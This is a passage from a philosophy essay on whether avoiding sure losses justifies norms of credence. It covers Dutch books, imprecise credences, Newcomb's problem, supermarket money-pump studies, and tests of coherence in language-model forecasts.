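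Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, tries to limit the damage. Suppose there are two such monks, Zee and Zed, and that Zee is 0.9 confident that it will snow while Zed is only 0.2 confident. For someone with ordinary wants, credence in a claim is the position of a $1 ticket on the scale between nothing and a dollar:

credence = (value of the ticket − value of $0) / (value of $1 − value of $0).

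This ratio is zero divided by zero for both monks. Their preferences are the same, so nobody could tell from their present preferences that their beliefs differ.

Elliott accepts this, but doubts that many philosophers ever reduced beliefs to a person's present preferences. On his reading, Ramsey took the strength of a belief to be a causal property that shapes preferences when the person also wants something. Zee's belief could then have a strength without affecting any preferences, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it. Elliott adds that the objection doesn't depend on the monk, because even people with ordinary wants may have preferences that fit several different sets of credences.

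The reply depends on there being a fact about what Zee would do if he wanted something, but making him want money might require changing him a great deal, and some of his beliefs might change too. The reply also doesn't show how an incoherent monk would be at fault. If Zee has Ruth's credences of 0.51, he could lose two cents, but he wouldn't mind. Someone with the same beliefs who cared only about money, like Christensen's simple agent, would mind. But her bets show a fault in the monk's beliefs only if we assume that the rationality of beliefs doesn't depend on what the believer wants. An evidentialist will accept that assumption, but it also implies that the loss isn't what makes the monk's beliefs irrational.

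### Bets that nobody can settle

Even when people want money, the prices they would pay for bets can misrepresent their confidence if the bets may never be settled. Suppose a historian is 0.8 confident that an ancient king died in winter, and thinks there is a 1% chance that a document will turn up to settle the matter, whether or not he did. A ticket that pays $1 if he died in winter is worth only 0.8 cents to her, because it will probably never pay. A ticket on the opposite claim is worth 0.2 cents. Neither price matches her credence, although their ratio of 4 to 1 matches her odds. If the seller promises a refund unless the matter is settled, the first ticket is worth 80 cents to her.

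The refund works only because the document is equally likely to turn up whether or not he died in winter. Often the evidence can come from only one side:

- Someone is 0.1 confident that a certain animal once lived on an island. Finding its bones would prove that it did, but nothing could prove that it didn't. With a refund, the ticket can't lose, so she will pay almost a dollar for it.
- Someone is 0.95 confident that every raven, past and future, is black. One white raven would refute this, but nobody can check every raven. With a refund, the ticket can't win, so she won't pay anything for it.

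In both cases evidence still bears on what the person should believe. A chronicle that mentions frozen roads at the king's funeral should make the historian more confident, even though it doesn't settle the question. Peirce thought it wrong to assume that any question can never be answered, and pointed out that people had recently discovered what the stars are made of. But a bookie can't settle a bet while the question remains open.

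If a judge knew every fact about the past, exactly one of Ruth's tickets on the ancient rain would pay, and she would lose two cents. But all the judge adds to the case against her is the fact that it either rained or didn't, and the accuracy argument uses this fact without any tickets. Whether or not it rained, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have been closer to the truth than Ruth's. Someone who accepts that argument can therefore criticize her without anyone learning which happened.

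### Which of these people am I?

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that no such criticism applies to one kind of credence about a person's own place in the world. Most uncertainty about one's place in the world is ordinary. If you wake without a clock, your credences about the time should reflect what you know about how long you usually sleep. The case of Dr Evil, who learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, is different. He could know every physical fact about both men and still wonder which of them he is. No physical process put him in one body instead of the other, so he has nothing further to learn about how he came to be in that body.

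Adlam first asks whether practical success could tell such a person what to believe. Suppose someone makes five copies of you, puts them in comas for a year, and gives them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies receive food in proportion to their numbers and, to simplify, their body masses end up in the same proportion. When they wake, they feel identical, and each must bet on which number is hers. Because their minds are alike, they will all bet the same way.

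| Whose winnings count | Best bet | Implied credence in having number 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy's equally | 1 (two copies win) | 1/5 |
| Each copy's in proportion to her mass | 10 (one copy, with 10/18 of the mass) | 5/9 |

Once the copies have decided whose winnings count, they have nothing more to learn about which odds are best. With a loaded die, by contrast, you can decide to win as much money as possible and still need to roll it many times to learn how to bet. Adlam concludes that credences like those of the copies express how much a person cares about each of the people she might be, and that rationality doesn't tell anyone whom to care about. Rationality may rule out negative weights, because these lead the copies to accept bets on which they all lose.

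Adlam answers the objection that you want only your own winnings by arguing that no strategy could favour you over the other copies, since they are all following it. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help either. To record one person's results over many trials, we would need some way of picking her out, and her question would then be an ordinary one about what happened to the person with that record.

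Adlam argues that the pursuit of truth doesn't help either, because we can ask which credences would be most accurate only after deciding whose accuracy counts. We could instead adopt a principle of indifference, on which you should divide your credence equally among the people you might be. But in ordinary cases it matters how we divide up the possibilities. Nobody thinks that a die is 50% likely to show a 1 on the grounds that it must show either a 1 or something else. We choose the right division by looking at how the die works, but we can't do the same for the people you might be, because no process assigns people to bodies.

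The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to read these credences off bets, but less convincing about belief in general. If you know that you are one of a million identical people in identical rooms, and that one of them will be in severe pain at noon, it seems reasonable to be fairly calm. This doesn't seem to be because you have decided to care little about that person. Adlam would say that we form such intuitions in ordinary cases, such as lotteries, and shouldn't trust them here. That may be so, but then the dispute is about whether the intuition is evidence, which the bets don't help to settle. In any case, the argument doesn't excuse Ruth, because a physical process determined whether it rained on her hill.

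### A reward for believing

Other beliefs have large effects that don't depend on whether they are true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of being offered a million pounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese. The textbook calls this belief practically useful but epistemically irrational. The case also shows that "practically useful" has two meanings, and the belief is useful in only one of them.

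Suppose you are offered a smaller reward, $1,000, for becoming 0.9 confident that it will snow tomorrow, when it is summer and your evidence supports a credence of 0.01. You would then pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it snows, though on your evidence the ticket is worth a penny. If you are offered such tickets at random prices, acting on 0.9 instead of 0.01 will cost you an average of (0.9 − 0.01)²/2, or about 40 cents a ticket, by the calculation that links ticket prices to the Brier score. The belief is a bad one if we judge it by the acts it licenses, but if we judge it by all its effects, including the reward, you should accept the offer unless you expect to be offered more than about 2,500 tickets.

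A Dutch book can't expose the fault, because credences of 0.9 in snow and 0.1 in no snow are coherent. And the less you expect to act on a belief, the less it harms you to be wrong. If someone paid Ruth a penny to change her opinion about ancient rain, she would come out ahead. So if only results matter, idle beliefs can still be criticised, but people should hold whichever ones are pleasant or profitable.

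### Clifford and James

The English mathematician William Clifford thought it was always wrong to hold a belief for its benefits. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), a shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship and sincerely comes to believe that it is safe. The ship sinks and the passengers drown. Clifford holds that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He extended this to the most trivial beliefs. Like Ramsey, he thought that a belief must have some influence on action, and he feared that believing even small things on poor evidence would make people credulous. His argument against believing for the sake of results therefore rests partly on results, and that part wouldn't apply to a single belief that left a person's habits intact.

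William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He thought we have two aims, to gain truth and to avoid error, and that Clifford had simply put avoiding error first. James allowed people to go beyond the evidence when it can't decide the question and the choice is live (both answers seem possible to them), forced (they can't avoid choosing) and momentous. This doesn't justify the belief about the moon, because the evidence decides that question and nobody finds the cheese hypothesis live.

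James's most persuasive examples are beliefs that help to make themselves true. Suppose a new acquaintance has a 0.3 chance of coming to like you if you hold back and a 0.8 chance if you are warm, and that you will be warm only if you expect him to like you. Either credence, 0.3 or 0.8, would fit your evidence once you held it. Choosing the higher one because you want a friend doesn't conflict with anything you know, so even Clifford could have allowed it. But James's main subject was religion, and believing in God doesn't make God exist, so there he has to rely on the claim that the choice is forced. This is harder to accept if belief comes in degrees, because a person who is 0.2 confident that God exists can still decide to pray, just as a patient may take a drug that has a 0.2 chance of working.

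### Letting the stakes affect confidence

Psychologists have found that people's confidence also varies with what is at stake. Gao, in *Should credence be sensitive to practical factors?*, describes someone buying a salmon sandwich for a friend. She tastes a free sample and, if her friend merely dislikes peanuts, is 0.8 confident that the sandwich contains none. If the friend has a serious allergy, her confidence drops to 0.7. If there is no allergy and she is in a hurry, it rises to 0.9. Gao argues that a moderate tendency like this is, all things considered, better for us than confidence that follows the evidence alone, because it helps us use our limited time and effort where they matter most.

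Gao accepts that letting confidence vary with the stakes falls short of ideal rationality and exposes people to a Dutch strategy, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Hannah is 0.8 confident of some claim and pays a bookie $4 for a ticket that pays $5 if it is true. The bookie then offers her a $4,000 ticket that pays $5,000 if it is true. The higher stakes lower her confidence to 0.6, so she is now willing to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $5 if the claim is false. If she buys it, she has spent $6 on two tickets that together pay $5 whether or not the claim is true. The bookie can cause the change in her confidence by making the large offer.

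An ideal reasoner wouldn't need this tendency to lower her confidence because of possible harm. If a severe allergic reaction is a hundred times worse than a disappointing lunch, she can keep her confidence at 0.8 and still refuse the sandwich because of the harm. Someone who lowers her confidence because of the harm, and then weighs the harm in full, counts it twice. Gao's case is about people who don't do this calculation.

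### Whether there are practical reasons to believe

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 that we can't explain epistemic rationality as a way of reaching our goals, even the goal of having true beliefs. Someone who doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed still has a strong reason to believe he was if she comes across strong evidence for it. Even if she would rather not know something, such as the end of a film she was hoping to watch, she has every reason to believe it once a reliable friend tells her. Her goals affect which questions she should look into, but not what the evidence supports once she has it.

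This also answers the charge of idleness well, since a belief about Russell's hand may be as useless as any belief can be. Most people have no interest in how many grains there are in a particular sandpit, and the person who wants to avoid the film's ending has an interest in not believing the truth about it. Both cases count against the reply, open to a defender of the goal-based view, that everyone has a general interest in the truth.

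In "No Exception for Belief" (2017), Susanna Rinard defends what she calls Equal Treatment, the principle that we should judge whether a belief is rational in the same way as any other state. If wearing a raincoat is rational when it maximizes expected value, then a belief is rational when holding it maximizes expected value. On this view, you should take the $1,000 and believe in the snow, if you can. One advantage is that a person who wonders what to believe gets a single answer, whereas telling her that the belief is practically rational but epistemically irrational doesn't settle what she should do.

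Critics reply that nobody can believe something for money. You can put on a raincoat because someone pays you to, but if someone offers you $1,000 to believe something about the weather, you end up thinking about the weather and not the money. Rinard (2019) grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody can believe anything without evidence, but argues that evidence can help produce a belief without being the person's reason for holding it. Suppose a patient decides, for the sake of her morale, to read only about people who recovered from her illness. Her reading helps convince her that she will recover, but her reason for believing it may be that she wants to feel better.

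This makes believing for practical reasons possible, but doesn't show that it is rational, and Kelly's example is still a difficulty. Suppose Ruth has read in a reliable biography that Russell was left-handed, and an eccentric offers her a dollar to believe that he was right-handed. Rinard can point out that people who ignore biographies are likely to make mistakes that cost more than a dollar. But if the eccentric could change only that belief, Equal Treatment would imply that Ruth should accept. It would also imply that she should accept the earlier offer of $100 for keeping her incoherent credences about tomorrow's rain.

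## What success in practice can and cannot settle

Ruth's credences fail the betting test, but other credences pass it and are absurd. Suppose Olive thinks that each sunrise makes the next one less likely. On her first day, her credence that the sun will rise is 1/2. After n sunrises in a row it is 1/(n + 2), and if the sun ever fails to rise, she will be certain that it has gone for good. Her credence in ten sunrises in a row starts out at

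1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/11 = 1/39,916,800.

After she has seen ten sunrises, her credence in an eleventh is 1/12, so she will sell for about 8 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the sun rises. If the sun did not rise, she would keep the 8 cents. When it does rise, she will lose about 92 cents, and she will lose slightly more on the next day's ticket. But her credences are coherent and she always conditionalizes, so by Skyrms's converse theorem no bookie can guarantee her a loss.

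Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) point out in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that someone who is 99% confident that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and 1% confident that it does, is coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief, and by one estimate its delay in providing treatment cost some 330,000 lives. Someone who is 99.9% confident that HIV causes AIDS and 1% confident that it doesn't is open to a Dutch book, but she would lose only about a cent on the dollar, and her beliefs are far closer to the truth.

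### Elga's two bets

Avoiding sure losses therefore leaves a person free to hold almost any credence. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that the credence must at least be exact. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Many philosophers think that so little evidence supports only a range of credences that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 0.1 to 0.8.

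Elga's objection uses two bets on a claim H. Someone tells you about both in advance and offers them one right after the other, and your opinion about H won't change in between.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

If your credence in H is exactly p, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25p for bet A and 25p − 10 for bet B. You will want A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so you will always want at least one. If your credence is instead the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10. On a natural view, you may take or leave a bet that looks good on some credences in your range and bad on others. You may then refuse both bets, even though accepting both would have made you $5 richer for certain.

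You haven't lost money by refusing, but another option would have left you better off in every case. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse, and that no sensible rule for acting on a range of credences forbids it.

Under one such rule, you bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, so you would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. But if your evidence is too thin to fix an exact credence, it is odd for it to fix an exact price. Under another rule, refusing bet A narrows your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so you will then want B. By the same rule, putting on a poncho would make you more confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is not evidence about the weather.

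The remaining rules require anyone who refuses A to accept B, either because she planned to or because refusing both would be an irrational sequence of choices. Elga answers with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose she is offered bet B on its own one day, and after refusing A on another. Her beliefs and what she could win or lose on B are the same both times, so B can't be optional on one day and compulsory on the other. Elga thinks that if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

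Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that these assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also defends imprecise credences against Elga. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, describe a rule for making such decisions by judging whole plans. It excludes any plan that is worse than some alternative on every credence in your range, and lets you pick any of the rest. "Refuse both" is $5 worse than "accept both" on every credence, so the rule excludes it. You may still take A alone, B alone or both, without narrowing your range.

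Sally must then stick to her plan, but like Ines with her egg and album, she never has to choose anything she considers worse. One reply in the essay's online discussion accepted that someone who picked a new plan at every step could still end up refusing both bets.

A believer in time-slice rationality will say that rationality doesn't require Sally to follow her earlier plan. According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga offers no further argument against this position and only asks readers to imagine someone refusing both. The two bets therefore don't show that credences must be exact.

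### Four meanings of "winning"

Clifton and DiGiovanni work on AI safety, and they wrote their essay against an attitude they often met in that community, that the right norms of rationality are simply the ones that win. They distinguish four things this could mean:

- never doing what is certain to turn out worse than an alternative
- doing well in the long run
- having done well so far
- recommending what already seems sensible

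Olive meets the first standard, and so does Sally if she excludes the right plans. In Clifton and DiGiovanni's view, the theorems show only that someone who avoids sure losses acts as if she had some exact credences and utilities. The theorems don't show which ones she should have, or that she should make decisions by calculating with them.

A reader replied that if Sally's choices fit some exact credence, that credence must at least lie within her range, because she could be asked to bet on anything and would bet at those odds. The answer was that the exact credence is only a mathematical way to describe her behaviour and need not be reasonable to hold. Maher and Christensen had the same disagreement about whether credences that fit a person's preferences are really hers.

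People who appeal to what seems sensible often complain that a theory of belief must be wrong if it implies that we have no idea whether our actions will make the distant future better or worse. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that if we judge actions by their consequences, whether advice feels right is not a separate test of it. Their answer goes slightly too far, because an unwelcome conclusion can be a reason to recheck the premises, though it can't show which premise is wrong.

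They conclude that we also need principles that don't rest on success. One is Occam's razor, which gives less weight to hypotheses with more entities or more complicated laws. Another is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities alike when nothing favours any of them. These principles can explain what is wrong with Olive. A steady sunrise is a simpler hypothesis than one that grows less likely every day, and it fits everything she has seen. Where these principles don't settle a question, the two authors prefer to suspend judgment, and they accept that this may leave us with no idea how to improve the distant future.

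Some readers complained that the essay argued against a view nobody holds, that avoiding guaranteed losses tells you everything about what to do. The authors pointed to the literature on Dutch books and money pumps, but agreed that they should have cited examples. The complaint is partly fair, because most defenders of those arguments claim only that coherence is necessary. Another reader thought that "winning" could include fitting the evidence and taking good advice, which would make further principles unnecessary. But if "winning" includes all that, we can no longer use it as an independent way to choose between principles.

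The most interesting objection was that imprecise credences leave a person less helpless than the authors suggest. Here is a version of it with made-up numbers. A project does either one unit of good or one unit of harm for each dollar it receives, and a donor's credence that it does good ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. She is about to read a report that gives the right verdict 60% of the time. She could give $500 whatever it says, or give $1,000 if it is favourable and nothing otherwise. On a credence of p, the two plans are worth

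500p − 500(1 − p) = 1000p − 500

and

1000 × [0.6p − 0.4(1 − p)] = 1000p − 400.

Following the report is better by 100 on every credence in her range, although she can't say whether it is better than giving nothing. The paper's defenders replied that research has side effects too, so she can't tell from this whether to read the report or do something else. Another reader then imagined a report that takes five seconds to look up.

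### The long run and the past

Some standards of success concern only the long run. The best-known is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016 for credences about mathematical claims that nobody has yet settled. It allows a reasoner to accept some sure losses, so the woman who would sell a ticket on Fermat's theorem for 90 cents needn't violate it. It rules out only unlimited exploitation, in which a trader with an efficient method could win without limit while risking only a limited sum.

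A trader can exploit Olive in the same way. Suppose he buys one of her tickets every morning until the sun fails to rise. The most he can lose is the 50 cents he pays on the first day. After ten sunrises he is $7.98 ahead, and if the sun keeps rising, his winnings will grow without limit.

But suppose Olive's cousin shares her opinions about the sun for a million days and then has ordinary ones. The trader will win almost a million dollars from the cousin and then stop winning, so the cousin meets the standard. Since a human life lasts about 30,000 days, this kind of guarantee doesn't constrain what anyone believes in a lifetime.

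Other guarantees concern repeated choices. A gambler with two slot machines can try both and gradually favour the one that has paid more. With a good rule for doing this, her average shortfall compared with always playing the better machine shrinks towards zero as she keeps playing. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this works only for someone who can see the results and try again. They care about whether a decision about AI leads to a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is permanent, nobody can learn from it and choose again.

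Similarly, a good record doesn't by itself show that a method will keep working or work elsewhere. "Go with your gut" may work well for judging people and badly for predicting the stock market, and we have some idea why. We trust a record when we think that whatever produced it still holds. If we support that belief only with another good record, we need a reason to trust that record too, and so on. Yudkowsky, whom the authors quote, points out that our past evidence fits two hypotheses equally well, that Occam's razor always works and that it worked until a certain date and then stopped. Olive could even use her failures to defend her method. It has been wrong every morning so far, which by her method is a reason to expect it to be right tomorrow.

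### Newcomb's problem

People can also agree on all the facts but disagree about what counts as doing better. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both.

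| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. A causal decision theorist takes both, because that gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the closed box already contains.

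In Newcomb's problem, evidential theorists will usually leave with far more money, which seems to show that their theory wins. Causal theorists reply that this compares people who faced different boxes, and that everyone who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Both sides agree about what everyone would be paid, so running the experiment a thousand times wouldn't settle the dispute. In the discussion of Clifton and DiGiovanni's essay, a defender likewise argued that an exact definition of "winning" already includes a decision theory, so it can't be used to choose one.

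Another reader thought the word was still useful, because a person's way of choosing affects which situations she gets into. This is clearer if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only for people who would leave the $1,000 even when they could see the million. Causal and evidential theorists will both take the $1,000 if they see the million, and the predictor foresees this, so they will usually find the second box empty. People who would leave the $1,000 nearly all get the million. But anyone standing in front of a full box still gets $1,000 more by taking both, which is the same problem the man in the desert had when he needed a lift.

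### What inconsistency costs

Whether inconsistent people lose money in practice is an empirical question. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, investigated it using supermarket records. They measured each household's inconsistency in money, and the following example illustrates their method with invented numbers.

In June, coffee costs $4 and ice cream $2, and a household buys two coffees and one ice cream for $10. In July, coffee costs $2 and ice cream $4, and it buys one coffee and two ice creams, again for $10. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only $8, so the household seems to prefer the June basket in June and the July basket in July. A trader who bought each basket in the month when it cost $8 and sold it to the household for $10 in the other month would make $4, or 20% of the $20 the household spent.

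Echenique and colleagues applied this measure to the food purchases of 494 American households from June 1991 to June 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 were inconsistent at some point. The average inconsistency was worth about 6% of the household's food spending, or $12.80 on a typical monthly bill of $213. Few households exceeded 10%. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households tended to be more inconsistent by this measure.

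No trader took this money, and the 6% may overstate the inconsistency. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon discount a shopper could have had. When they allowed for errors of that size, no violation was large enough to rule out a perfectly consistent household. They acknowledge that their test is too lenient by design, but they had to assume errors a fifth as large before it rejected consistency in even 5% of cases. It is also hard to know what a given number of violations means, because simulated shoppers who bought at random produced only three or four inconsistent households out of 494, far fewer than the real shoppers did.

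Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in a comment on the article, show that the measure's average is too hard to compute for large data sets. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, defend the amount of money that could be pumped as a useful measure, but distinguish two kinds of pump that correspond to two standards of rational buying.

Arkes and colleagues asked more directly whether anyone has shown that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and circular preferences, and none described anyone being repeatedly exploited. They then turned to preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers lottery A but values A at $3 and B at $5. She pays $5 for B, going $3 into debt, swaps it for A, and sells A for $3 to repay the debt, which leaves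 her with no ticket and no money.

Of 1,036 articles on this subject, only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds. In a third, reversals did not become rarer, but their average cost fell by 39%. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence that made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one, about hypothetical bets, was worth a closer look.

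The authors warn that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm is not evidence that it does none, since many researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test. The four experiments also give the pragmatic argument some support, because people did lose money when a trader was there to exploit them, and most then became more consistent. This fits Rabinowicz's conclusion that consistency is worth having when you would otherwise be exploited.

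Keeping beliefs consistent also takes time. Arkes and colleagues estimate that someone who holds 20 beliefs about each of 150 people would have to compare 4,498,500 pairs to check that no two conflict. At a second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, and it would still miss the football fan's mistake, because that mistake involves three credences.

Even if incoherence does no harm, it might still be a sign of inaccurate beliefs. Arkes and colleagues know of only one study that has tested this for a decision that matters. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, to estimate how common prostate cancer is, how reliable the screening test is, and how likely a man with a given result is to have the disease. They checked each person's answers for consistency with one another and for accuracy against the medical evidence. The correlation between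 consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This counts against recommending coherence as a way to get better results.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have found a closer link between coherence and accuracy in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They can easily ask a model hundreds of related questions in separate conversations, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. They can also measure its coherence before anyone knows what will happen.

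In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treated a model's probabilities as market prices and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. They used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the denial check 58% of the time on questions from forecasting websites.

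Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores, but this depended heavily on the consistency check. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was 0.92 on the website questions. For the denial check, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. The researchers think the link exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

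They also tried to make a forecaster more consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions, calculated the consistent prices a trader would push the answers towards, and reported those instead. This made forecasts more consistent on the check it used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate, since one who says 50% to everything passes the denial check perfectly.

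Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, one question at a time, for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. One model made the football fan's mistake. It gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, but 0.8167 to the return falling in either one. A trader who spreads a dollar of stakes over the three bets is sure to make about 1.1 cents.

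The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in a very similar order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the actual stock prices, which could have affected their accuracy.

The researchers also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B for forecasts. Adding an irrelevant remark to the question could make the forecasts much less coherent. Mentioning a hunch that the probability was about 70%, or saying that the user was feeling optimistic, had the largest effects, and even mentioning morning coffee had some effect. Chance explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were the same every time. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the incoherence almost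 disappeared. Rabinowicz's point about people who decide things separately seems to apply here too.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that the usual way of training models can cause this sort of incoherence. Suppose half of a model's training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups of authors write in different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly might then give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a question is in one style and 0.4 when it is in the other. A trader could use the first style to sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents, then use the second to buy an identical ticket from it for 40 cents, making 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

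Dragonevskiy also trained small models against an opponent that looks for bets like these. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, became almost fully coherent, but it was nearly certain of its answers to most of the questions, so part of the improvement came from overconfidence.
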